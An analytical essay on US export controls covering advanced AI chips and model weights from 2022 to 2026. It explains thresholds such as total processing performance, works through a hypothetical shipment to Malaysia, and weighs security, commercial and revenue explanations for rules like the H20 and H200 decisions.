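# What explains the content of export controls on advanced AI chips and model weights

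## What do the rules contain, and what would explain them?

Export controls require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or sharing them with foreign persons. In October 2022 the United States applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make such chips, mainly targeting China. American officials tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 formally extended them to the whole world and to AI models. Four months later they stopped enforcing that extension. In January 2026 they opened a path for some sales to China, and in November 2026 they closed other routes.

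An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The American company Nvidia sells one called the H100, and large data centers hold thousands of them. Training a model on such chips produces its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, which are stored in a computer file. A developer can publish that file ("open" weights) or keep it private and let customers use the model over the internet ("closed" weights).

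The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces most of the controls. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act lets BIS keep a list of controlled items, require licenses and prohibit unauthorized shipments, according to the agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments before the rule becomes law. The latest large rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on the day it was published, with sixty days for comments afterwards. Much of the argument over a rule can therefore end before outsiders see the text.

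### How a control works

An exporter first determines whether American law applies to an item. It applies to goods of US origin and everything that leaves from the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. It also applies to foreign goods with enough American content, usually 25 percent, and to some foreign goods with no American parts.

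The foreign direct product rules cover that last group. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad can be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or whose essential equipment is. Each rule also sets a condition on where the item is going or who will receive it. These rules matter a great deal for chips because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's most advanced ones. Whether a shipment subject to the EAR needs a license depends on the content of the rules.

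A rule's content consists of the choices policymakers make about seven things: the item, destination, end user, end use, review policy, exceptions and conditions.

Every item on BIS's control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which includes a digit for the category (such as 4 for computers) and a letter for the group (A is equipment, D software, E technology). 3A090 covers advanced chips and 4A090 the computers that contain them, while 4E091 covered certain closed model weights, as technology, until November 2026. For chips, the main tests are total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, and performance density, which relates that power to the chip's area. BIS can also widen an entry without changing those tests. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes how it did so in December 2024 by adding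 high-bandwidth memory, a component that feeds data to AI chips.

The EAR sort destination countries into lettered groups. The group that comes up most is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. In October 2023 BIS extended the chip license requirements from China and Macau to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

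Some rules also depend on who receives the item. They may cover a type of company. Since 2023, for example, an exporter has needed a license to sell advanced chips to a firm headquartered in China, wherever the firm takes delivery. Other rules apply to foreign parties that BIS names on its Entity List. Exports to these parties need a license, and each entry sets its own license requirement and review policy. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* lets officials list a party when they have reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to think it threatens American security or foreign policy interests.

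BIS can set even narrower controls by sending a single company an is-informed letter, which tells it that particular shipments or customers now require a license. The agency doesn't have to publish a rule first, and it can give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. The best-known letter went to the AI developer Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a license before any foreign person could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic announced on June 30 that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the requirement. Letters like this become public only when a recipient or a journalist discloses them, so any history of the controls probably has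 gaps.

End use is separate from end user. A harmless company may plan a use that BIS restricts, such as work for a foreign military intelligence service or, since November 2026, renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

When an export needs a license, the stated review policy largely determines the application's chance of approval. Exporters should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, while a presumption of approval makes the license closer to a registration. Case-by-case review leaves the decision to officials. When BIS moved some chips for China from denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it predicted about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of success. Where several review policies cover one shipment, BIS applies all of them.

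Exceptions let exporters ship some goods without applying for a license. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes two for less powerful chips that are not used in data centers, one of which still requires the exporter to notify BIS and wait 25 days. Conditions are what the exporter must promise or do to get permission, and the January 2026 rule has an unusually long list of them. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they are exported.

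### One shipment to Malaysia

Suppose that in December 2026 an American server maker sells 1,000 H100 chips to a Malaysian company that runs a data center near Kuala Lumpur and rents out computing power.

The H100 is easy to classify. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts its total processing performance at 15,832, and both the chip and the servers built around it are on the control list. Shipping them directly from a factory in Asia would not avoid the controls, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing still applies to every destination, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

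The server maker next checks the destination country. Until November 19, 2026, an exporter needed a license for about 40 countries regardless of the buyer, and Malaysia was not one of them, at least under the rules that BIS was enforcing. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the number at about 45 now. The additions are Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning that someone passes the chips on to a buyer who could not lawfully get them. The server maker therefore needs a license, but it would not need one under this requirement if the buyer had an American parent company. It would instead report each shipment to BIS monthly, including the parties, their parent companies, the product and the quantity, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

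The exporter then checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List or owned by a listed company. BIS suspended a rule on affiliates that are at least half owned by listed companies, and *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (Edelman, 2025) gave November 10, 2026 as the date set for its return. A Chinese parent would cause a different problem. In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case review for the same chip going to a customer inside China but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary of the policies after November, describes case-by-case review for certain lower-performance items going to China or to companies based there. The two accounts do not quite match, so an exporter could not be sure which standard would apply.

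The hardest question is who will use the chips. Since November, an exporter has needed a license if it knows that a data center anywhere abroad gives companies from China or other D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or 758 H100s by National Law Review's calculation. The Malaysian company would stay below that limit if it rented 400 of its 1,000 new chips to Chinese firms and had no other such customers, but would exceed it if it rented them 800. The total also includes computing power that it already rents to such firms, and power at linked sites.

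To show that it lacks this knowledge, the server maker must obtain the data center's records of its customer checks. If the data center refuses, BIS presumes that the server maker has the knowledge. BIS also reads a 2023 control as covering any data center where a single Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This reading sets no minimum size, so it could cover a small facility with one dominant tenant. An American parent company gives no protection from either control.

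No exception applies here, since the older ones are for chips outside data centers and the new data center control allows none. The server maker applies for a license, and BIS reviews the application case by case. Greenberg Traurig notes that for Malaysia, BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The decision therefore depends partly on Malaysian officials over whom the exporter has no influence.

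Even after an export is licensed, the exporter must tell the buyer that some later uses would need separate permission. If the data center takes on Chinese customers a year later and crosses the threshold, its owner then needs a license, although the chips have not moved.

### The record since 2022

The same sale in October 2026, to a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese customers, would have needed no license in practice. The table lists the change responsible for this difference and the main changes before it. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the rule that began the series. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) gives the terms of the January 2025 rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*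 (2025) covers the decision not to enforce it.

| Date | Instrument | Change | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Published rule | New controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, aimed mainly at China and Macau | Mondaq |
| October 2023 | Two published rules | Performance density becomes a test for chips; license requirements extend to 43 countries | Mondaq |
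| December 2024 | Two published rules | Control on high-bandwidth memory; two more foreign direct product rules; over 140 Entity List additions | Mondaq |
| January 2025 | Published rule (AI Diffusion Framework) | Worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and for some closed model weights | Wiley Rein |
| May 2025 | Announcement and guidance | BIS stops enforcing the Framework, whose text stays in the EAR | Mondaq |
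| August 2025 | Individual licenses | Officials begin to license Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market; Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to pay the government 15 percent of such revenue | President Trump, in public remarks |
| January 2026 | Published rule | Case-by-case review replaces presumption of denial for H200-class and weaker chips going to China and Macau, with conditions | BIS |
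| June 2026 | Is-informed letter | Anthropic needs a license to give foreign persons two of its models; withdrawn within three weeks | Mondaq |
| November 2026 | Published rule | New control on data centers that serve Chinese companies; license requirement for five more countries; formal end of the Framework, including its control on weights | BIS |

### What needs explaining

An explanation of this record should answer four questions that are easily confused: why officials adopted a rule at all, why they adopted it when they did, why they chose its particular provisions, and why it tightened or loosened the controls.

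The November 2026 rule shows why the decision to regulate, the timing and the details need separate explanations. Chinese companies were renting computing power in Southeast Asia, which reasonably explains why officials wanted some rule. But National Law Review traces the practice back to the early 2020s, so it cannot explain why the rule came in November 2026 and not two years earlier. Nor can it explain why officials chose a threshold of 12 million TPP, when the Framework had let a single customer receive 26.9 million a year without a license, or why they exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products and posts for shoppers and social media users.

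A single rule can tighten some controls and loosen others, which makes it hard to judge whether the controls became stricter overall. In January 2026 BIS softened the review policy for China but attached a page of conditions. In November 2026 it tightened the controls for Malaysia and, in the same document, abolished the control on model weights. A rule can also remain in force on paper without being enforced, as the Framework did for eighteen months after BIS announced that it would ignore it. A claim that the controls "got tougher" in some year therefore means little unless it specifies which dimension of the controls changed, for which destination, and whether anyone was enforcing the text.

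There are several competing explanations, and more than one can be true of the same rule. Officials may draw the lines where they think computing power starts to matter for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. Chip companies may get the lines moved to protect their sales, or officials may move them to keep foreign customers from turning to Chinese suppliers. Humanitarian concern may also matter, since BIS treats protecting human rights as an interest that can justify an Entity List entry. An advocacy coalition, a group of people in and outside government who share policy beliefs and act together over years, may have had its ideas ready before 2022 and written them into the first rule. The text may also depend on which office drafts it. BIS (2026), for example, announced the November rule as the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Foreign governments may shape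 the rules by retaliating, by bargaining, or by adopting or refusing similar controls.

Two families of theory address how the rules change over time. According to theories of gradual change, officials rarely start over and usually add to old rules, neglect them or use them for new purposes. According to theories of sudden change, rules stay the same until a focusing event, such as a scandal or an unexpected technical advance, draws attention to a problem and makes action easier.

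## How do security aims set the technical limits on chips?

Officials have justified the chip controls mainly on security grounds. In the first rule in the series, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernize its armed forces, citing faster military planning, autonomous systems for radar and jamming, surveillance, and the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS later put more weight on large AI models. A revision under the same title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), listed cyber attacks among the possible uses of models trained on advanced chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

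These aims help explain why the controls cover a whole country. Some older controls applied only when the person involved knew of a prohibited use, such as a missile program. China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian and military industry, and BIS argued in 2022 that this made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses. BIS therefore required a license for every buyer in China and presumed it would refuse most applications. But these aims don't determine how powerful a chip must be before officials restrict it.

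### From a relative lead to the largest possible one

Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". When a commenter later raised the speech, BIS replied that the 2022 controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described.

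A government that wants to stay a set number of generations ahead can use a sliding scale, raising the limit whenever American companies bring out better chips so that older ones become exportable. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2024, so a government content with a two-generation lead could have allowed exports of the A100 once the B200 arrived. A government that wants the largest possible lead leaves the limit where it is, and the gap between what Americans can buy and what China can buy grows with each generation. BIS set its main limit at a TPP of 4,800 in 2022 and kept that number in 2023. The H100's TPP is about three times that limit, and the B200's is more than seven times.

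The change of aim also widens the range of things worth controlling. China's ability to make older chips itself matters less if the policy allows it to have them anyway. But to keep its lead as large as possible, the United States also has to hold back the components and machines that Chinese companies would use to catch up.

Taken literally, Sullivan's principle would justify a ban on every chip, but BIS never went that far. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, one purpose of the controls was to limit the damage to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced chips to China. Even on a sympathetic account, the threshold in the rule is therefore a compromise between security and commercial interests.

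### How BIS measures a chip

Since October 2023 BIS has defined total processing performance as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate calculations, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform at its theoretical peak. Each calculation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic step in training or running an AI model. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. Including it puts chips that do many less precise calculations on the same scale as chips that do fewer, more precise ones. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give 4,800.

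If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. BIS disregards the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips over zeros.

The 2022 rule used a looser version of the same measure. Commenters complained that the word "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry. The rule also used the bit length of the longest input or output of a calculation. Many chips multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the total in 32 bits, so an exporter could have read the rule as giving these chips a score four times higher than their 8-bit inputs would. BIS worked out the new definition with one of the technical advisory committees through which it consults industry.

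The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only processor dies made with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors count toward this area, so a designer cannot lower a chip's performance density by attaching cheap silicon made with an older process.

In 2022 BIS controlled a chip only if it had both a score of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it replaced this test with two tiers.

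| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The first tier covers the most powerful data center chips. The second covers chips that a buyer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. Exporters could ship these second-tier chips to China after notifying BIS, unless BIS objected.

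### Five Nvidia chips

Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, without sparsity. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992. The die measures 826 square millimeters, so the performance density is 4,992 / 826 = 6.0. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 and, on a die of 814 square millimeters, a performance density of 19.4.

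Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China after the 2022 rule. They have the computing power of the A100 and H100 but slower links to other chips. The H20 came after the 2023 rule. It reportedly performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and, on a die the size of the H100's, a density of 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Main link to other chips (GB per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
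|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not controlled: link too slow | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Not controlled: link too slow | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Would not have been controlled: TPP too low | Not controlled: just below the second tier |

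The H20's TPP is only 32 points below 2,400, the level at which the 2023 rule would have put it in the second tier. Its performance density is low because its die is large for its processing power. A chip with the same TPP and the H100's density would have needed only about 122 square millimeters of silicon, and that density would have put it in the top tier. A company can therefore stay under the density limit by using far more silicon than it needs to reach a given TPP.

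### Why BIS dropped the link-speed test

The 2022 test had a reasonable technical basis. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips sit idle for part of the time if the links between them are slow. BIS could therefore hope to allow the sale of powerful individual chips while preventing anyone from combining them into a powerful cluster.

The trouble was that the two tests applied together, so a company had to fail only one of them to escape the control, and slowing the links was much the cheaper way. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia designed its chips for China around exactly this parameter. BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered nearly the same ability to train AI models as the controlled ones. It could have lowered the limit to 300 gigabytes per second, but that would have invited another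 redesign. It removed the test from 3A090 and relied on computing power, which a manufacturer cannot cut without making the chip less useful to the buyer. (In its reply to one commenter BIS wrote that it was keeping the test. The revised 3A090 does not contain it, although a weaker control on less powerful chips does.)

Later events supported that decision. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The slow links between the chips made training harder, but DeepSeek used software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them.

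BIS added performance density to stop a different workaround, in which a buyer orders more of a smaller chip. If an A100 were cut into three equal parts, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density of 6.0. The 2022 rule would not have covered these parts, but the 2023 rule puts them in the top tier because each has a TPP above 1,600 and a density above 5.92. If the A100 were cut into four, each part would have a TPP of only 1,248, and the 2023 rule would not cover it. BIS evidently accepted that, perhaps because it is harder to get good performance from many small chips than from a few large ones.

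### Memory and machines

By 2024 the controls also had a gap unrelated to Nvidia's redesigns, because Chinese companies could still buy huge quantities of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM stacks memory chips on top of each other and supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. Almost all advanced AI chips depend on it, since a processor can work only as fast as data reaches it. CSIS cites an estimate that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. The most important Chinese buyer was Huawei, which designs its own AI chips and got most of its HBM from Samsung of South Korea.

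In December 2024 BIS controlled HBM with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, a limit that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. As with processors, the agency limited density because a cap on total bandwidth would have let buyers use a larger number of smaller stacks. CSIS gives a cutoff of 3.3, below which sales to China remained possible under tight conditions. That figure appears to be the limit of a license exception for older memory, and officials told CSIS that they meant to keep sales of HBM2, a generation introduced in 2016, possible.

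The same rule extended the controls on chipmaking machines. According to CSIS, many of the additions were meant to obstruct multipatterning, a technique that had let the Chinese manufacturer SMIC make advanced chips for Huawei with older equipment. BIS also claimed authority over certain foreign machines that contain even one chip made with American tools, and told exporters to treat any chip inside a machine as a warning sign that the rule applied. These provisions fit Sullivan's aim, since limits on Nvidia's exports do little to preserve a lead if Huawei can make a substitute. BIS wrote that it wanted to "slow" China's efforts to produce its own AI chips.

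But the HBM control does not apply to memory that is already attached to a processor. For those products BIS relied on the existing processor limits, and neither TPP nor performance density measures memory. So after December 2024 an exporter needed a license to sell Huawei a stack of HBM, and would probably have been refused, while the published chip limits still did not cover the H20, which comes with 96 gigabytes of HBM. The distinction makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to stop China from manufacturing AI chips than if they wanted to keep AI computing power out of China altogether.

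### Do the limits follow the threat?

If security aims determine what the rules contain, the limits should match the chips' military usefulness, and officials should close loopholes once they know about them.

The limits roughly separate more dangerous chips from less dangerous ones, but they measure the ability to train AI models, which is at least one step away from military use. For example, engineers who simulate nuclear explosions generally need precise 64-bit arithmetic. On 64-bit numbers alone, the H100 would score about 4,288, below the limit of 4,800. It is controlled because of the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The separate control on supercomputers fits the argument about weapons much more closely. It covers systems that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit calculations per second (or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones) within 41,600 cubic feet.

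One commenter objected in 2023 that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS agreed that some do, but answered that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers that help design them, need advanced chips. This answer justifies controlling advanced chips in general, but it doesn't explain why the controls should start at 4,800.

BIS seems to have chosen the 4,800 limit with one product in mind, Nvidia's A100. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, and its main link runs at exactly the 600 gigabytes per second specified in the first rule. The previous flagship, the V100, has a TPP of about 2,000, so any limit between those two figures would have divided Nvidia's flagship chips in the same way. The security case may explain why BIS wanted to restrict the A100 and not the V100, but it cannot explain why BIS chose 4,800 over 3,000 or 4,000. When BIS explained the revised entry,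 it also did not show how it derived the performance density figure of 5.92. A chip with that density and a TPP of 4,800 would be about 811 square millimeters, almost the size of the H100's die. Government agencies with the same information about China disagreed about where to set the 2023 limit, which would be surprising if the threat alone determined it.

The 2023 rule also distinguishes some chips by their intended market, which has even less to do with military usefulness. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 5 falls in the second tier if its maker designed or marketed it for data centers, but is exempt if its maker designed and marketed it for video games. BIS said it did not want the rule to cover more and more consumer chips as they improved. The distinction mostly protects a civilian market, although gaming chips may well be less convenient for training large models.

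BIS has a better record on closing loopholes. In 2023 it addressed slower links, small chips and purchases by foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and in 2024 it addressed memory. Commercial motives alone are hard to reconcile with these changes, because BIS restricted products that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rule.

The delays are harder to explain. The A800 and H800 stayed outside the controls for about a year, and HBM for more than two. The hardest delay to explain is the one over rented computing power. In the 2023 rule, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were using data centers outside China that held controlled chips, and it asked cloud companies how it might regulate this. BIS did not adopt a control designed for such data centers until its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Security concerns can explain why officials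 wanted to close that loophole, but not the three years between the two rules.

### Poor proxies and bought time

A more basic objection is that hardware limits are a poor proxy for what an AI system can do. TPP is a theoretical peak, and real performance depends on memory, software and the number of chips. The rule limits each chip but not how many a customer buys, and on paper seven H20s provide more computing power than one H100. The H20 is also better at running finished models than its TPP suggests. Generating text requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and the H20's memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's, although its TPP is only 15 percent as high. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so a fixed limit on chips restricts less over time.

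I think the objection is correct about measurement, but it matters less than it seems to.

Officials who want to control chips at the border have to base limits on something they can measure there. An exporter can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) before shipping it, but nobody can know in advance what a customer's future model will be able to do.

Defenders of the controls can also reply that delaying China is worthwhile even if it eventually catches up. The commenter who doubted that Chinese weapons need advanced chips also expected China to develop such chips if it had to, "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". That would come close to meeting Sullivan's aim, since a lead is a matter of time. Squire Patton Boggs says the December 2024 rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI. BIS similarly defended the immediate start of the 2022 controls,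 arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment.

This is a reasonable defense of having controls, but it makes security a weaker explanation of their details, because almost any limit causes some delay. A TPP limit of 3,000 would cause more delay than one of 4,800, and a limit of 6,000 would cause less, so officials who want delay must still decide how many sales to give up for it.

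The same difficulty arises when the controls loosen. In January 2026 BIS dropped its presumption of denial for H200 sales to China. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same computing power, which is more than three times the limit of 4,800. China had not abandoned military-civil fusion or its plans to modernize its forces. But Nvidia was by then selling a newer generation of chips in the United States, so allowing the H200 roughly fits the old sliding scale. Security could still explain the decision if officials had gone back to wanting a relative lead, but then their aim would have changed without any change in the threat.

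## How do sales, competition and lobbying change the rules?

The H200 decision is easier to understand if officials were considering sales as well as threats. But "commercial interests" can mean at least three things, and each should affect the text of a rule differently.

Officials may worry about what export controls cost the country as a whole. American chip companies pay for research partly out of foreign sales, and a Chinese customer who cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei and so fund a competitor's research. Officials who reason this way would probably set limits near the level that foreign suppliers can match, and apply them equally to every American seller. Under a similar provision already in the EAR, BIS reviews applications case by case for some supercomputer and chipmaking uses when an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job.

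Interest-group theory instead explains controls by who gains and who loses from them. A control can cost one company billions of dollars a year, while its benefits are spread so thinly across the population that almost nobody has a reason to hire a lobbyist to defend them. The company therefore lobbies harder than the beneficiaries do, and wins exceptions. If so, we would expect limits set just above a particular company's product, and narrow exceptions. The theory fits security policy less well than it fits sugar tariffs, for example, because defense agencies and some members of Congress argue for the public's interest as part of their job.

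The government may also want something for itself. Permission to export is valuable, so officials can charge for it or trade it for concessions from another government. A rule written for this purpose is likely to include a way to collect payment and to leave officials a lot of discretion, since they cannot sell a permission that exporters get automatically.

### From the H20 to the H200

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD's MI308 faced the same restriction, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia (2025) later reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and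 had taken a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

None of the three market explanations accounts for this decision. Officials stopped a product worth billions of dollars and, as far as anyone has reported, asked for nothing in return. They also tested for memory speed, which the published chip limits did not cover.

The U.S. government reversed its position on Nvidia's H20 chip in July. After its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licenses. But Huang's appeal coincided with trade negotiations between the United States and China. In May, the United States had restricted exports of chip-design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, and it withdrew the restriction once Beijing agreed to resume some sales, according to The Wire China.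 S&P Global dates that withdrawal to July 2, shortly before Nvidia's announcement. The timing is therefore consistent with both a successful appeal by Nvidia and a bargain between the two governments.

In August, Trump asked for 20 percent of the revenue from these sales and settled for 15 after negotiating with Huang (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). The government did not turn the arrangement into a regulation, as Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed to analysts (Observer, *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates*, 2025). On the same call, she said that some Chinese customers had received licenses but that Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them (Nvidia, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). By then, Nvidia had reportedly halted H20 production because the Chinese government objected to the chip.

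On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him defending the policy as good for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. BIS carried out the decision in January 2026 by moving to case-by-case review. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, predicted in a press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In the rule itself, however, BIS claims an exemption from an executive order on deregulation on the grounds that the rule's main direct benefit is to national security.

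### Whose interests do the conditions serve?

The conditions in the January rule are better evidence of motive than these statements, because several of them cost somebody money.

| Condition | Interest it most directly serves |
|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second | Nvidia's and AMD's sales, with the newest chips held back for security |
| Exports to China and Macau limited to half of US shipments of the same product | American chip buyers; the US lead in computing power |
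| No delay to American orders and no diversion of manufacturing capacity | American chip buyers |
| Testing by an American laboratory on US soil | Verification; tariff revenue |
| Easier review only for chips exported from the United States | Tariff revenue |
| No military users; customer screening; a list of remote users; limits on transferring models trained on the chips | Security |

The performance ceiling closely tracks existing products, much as the 4,800 limit did in 2022. AMD rates the MI325X at about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or a TPP of about 20,900, with memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The ceiling is only just above that chip's TPP and well below that of Nvidia's B200, which is about 36,000. A ceiling of 16,000 would have allowed Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of 15,832, but excluded the MI325X, made by Nvidia's main American competitor.

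Including AMD makes the rule look less like a favor to one company. But the ceiling does not match the level of foreign competition either. The H200 was better than anything China made, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*, so officials who wanted only to match Chinese suppliers could have set a much lower limit.

The volume limit also has a less obvious effect. It depends on how much of the same product the exporter has shipped to American customers since launch, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero. BIS also confined the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Nvidia thus cannot repeat what it did with the A800 and H800 by designing a new chip just below the ceiling. (BIS's explanation of the limit counts chips, while the binding text counts their total computing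 power. For a single model the two come to the same thing.)

The allowance for the H200 is large because American customers had bought many of the chips before moving on to newer ones. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate of just under a million chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply, which is a much weaker aim than keeping the largest possible lead.

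The promise to serve American customers first resembles a requirement in an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before selling to China and other embargoed countries. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of chips, supported the bill, while Nvidia and the White House opposed it. In December 2025, lawmakers left it out of the annual defense bill. About six weeks later, BIS required a similar promise from exporters in its own rule. The cloud companies got much of what they wanted despite losing in Congress, at least for sales under the new policy. This does not show that they asked BIS for it, since officials may have added the condition themselves to answer an obvious objection to the sales.

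The testing requirement is the best evidence for the revenue explanation. BIS justifies it as a way to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter claims. A laboratory in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, could do that. But the rule requires testing in the United States, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that chips shipped to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States for inspection on their way to China, which makes them subject to a 25 percent import tariff, according to Nvidia's quarterly report (2026).

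The rule mentions neither a fee nor a tariff, but according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the tariff took effect in parallel and uses the same performance thresholds. Tang and Tran say that BIS chose this route so that the United States could collect the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the charge falls on an import. The rule requires the whole shipment to enter the United States, even though the laboratory may test only a sample. An American laboratory may be harder for foreign interests to influence, but that might justify sending only the samples.

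The sums are small for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so the tariff would have raised only about $600 million even if it applied to the full sale price. Trump may have expected more. Huang had called China a $50 billion market, and a quarter of that would be $12.5 billion. Or the money may have mattered mainly as a visible return for a controversial concession.

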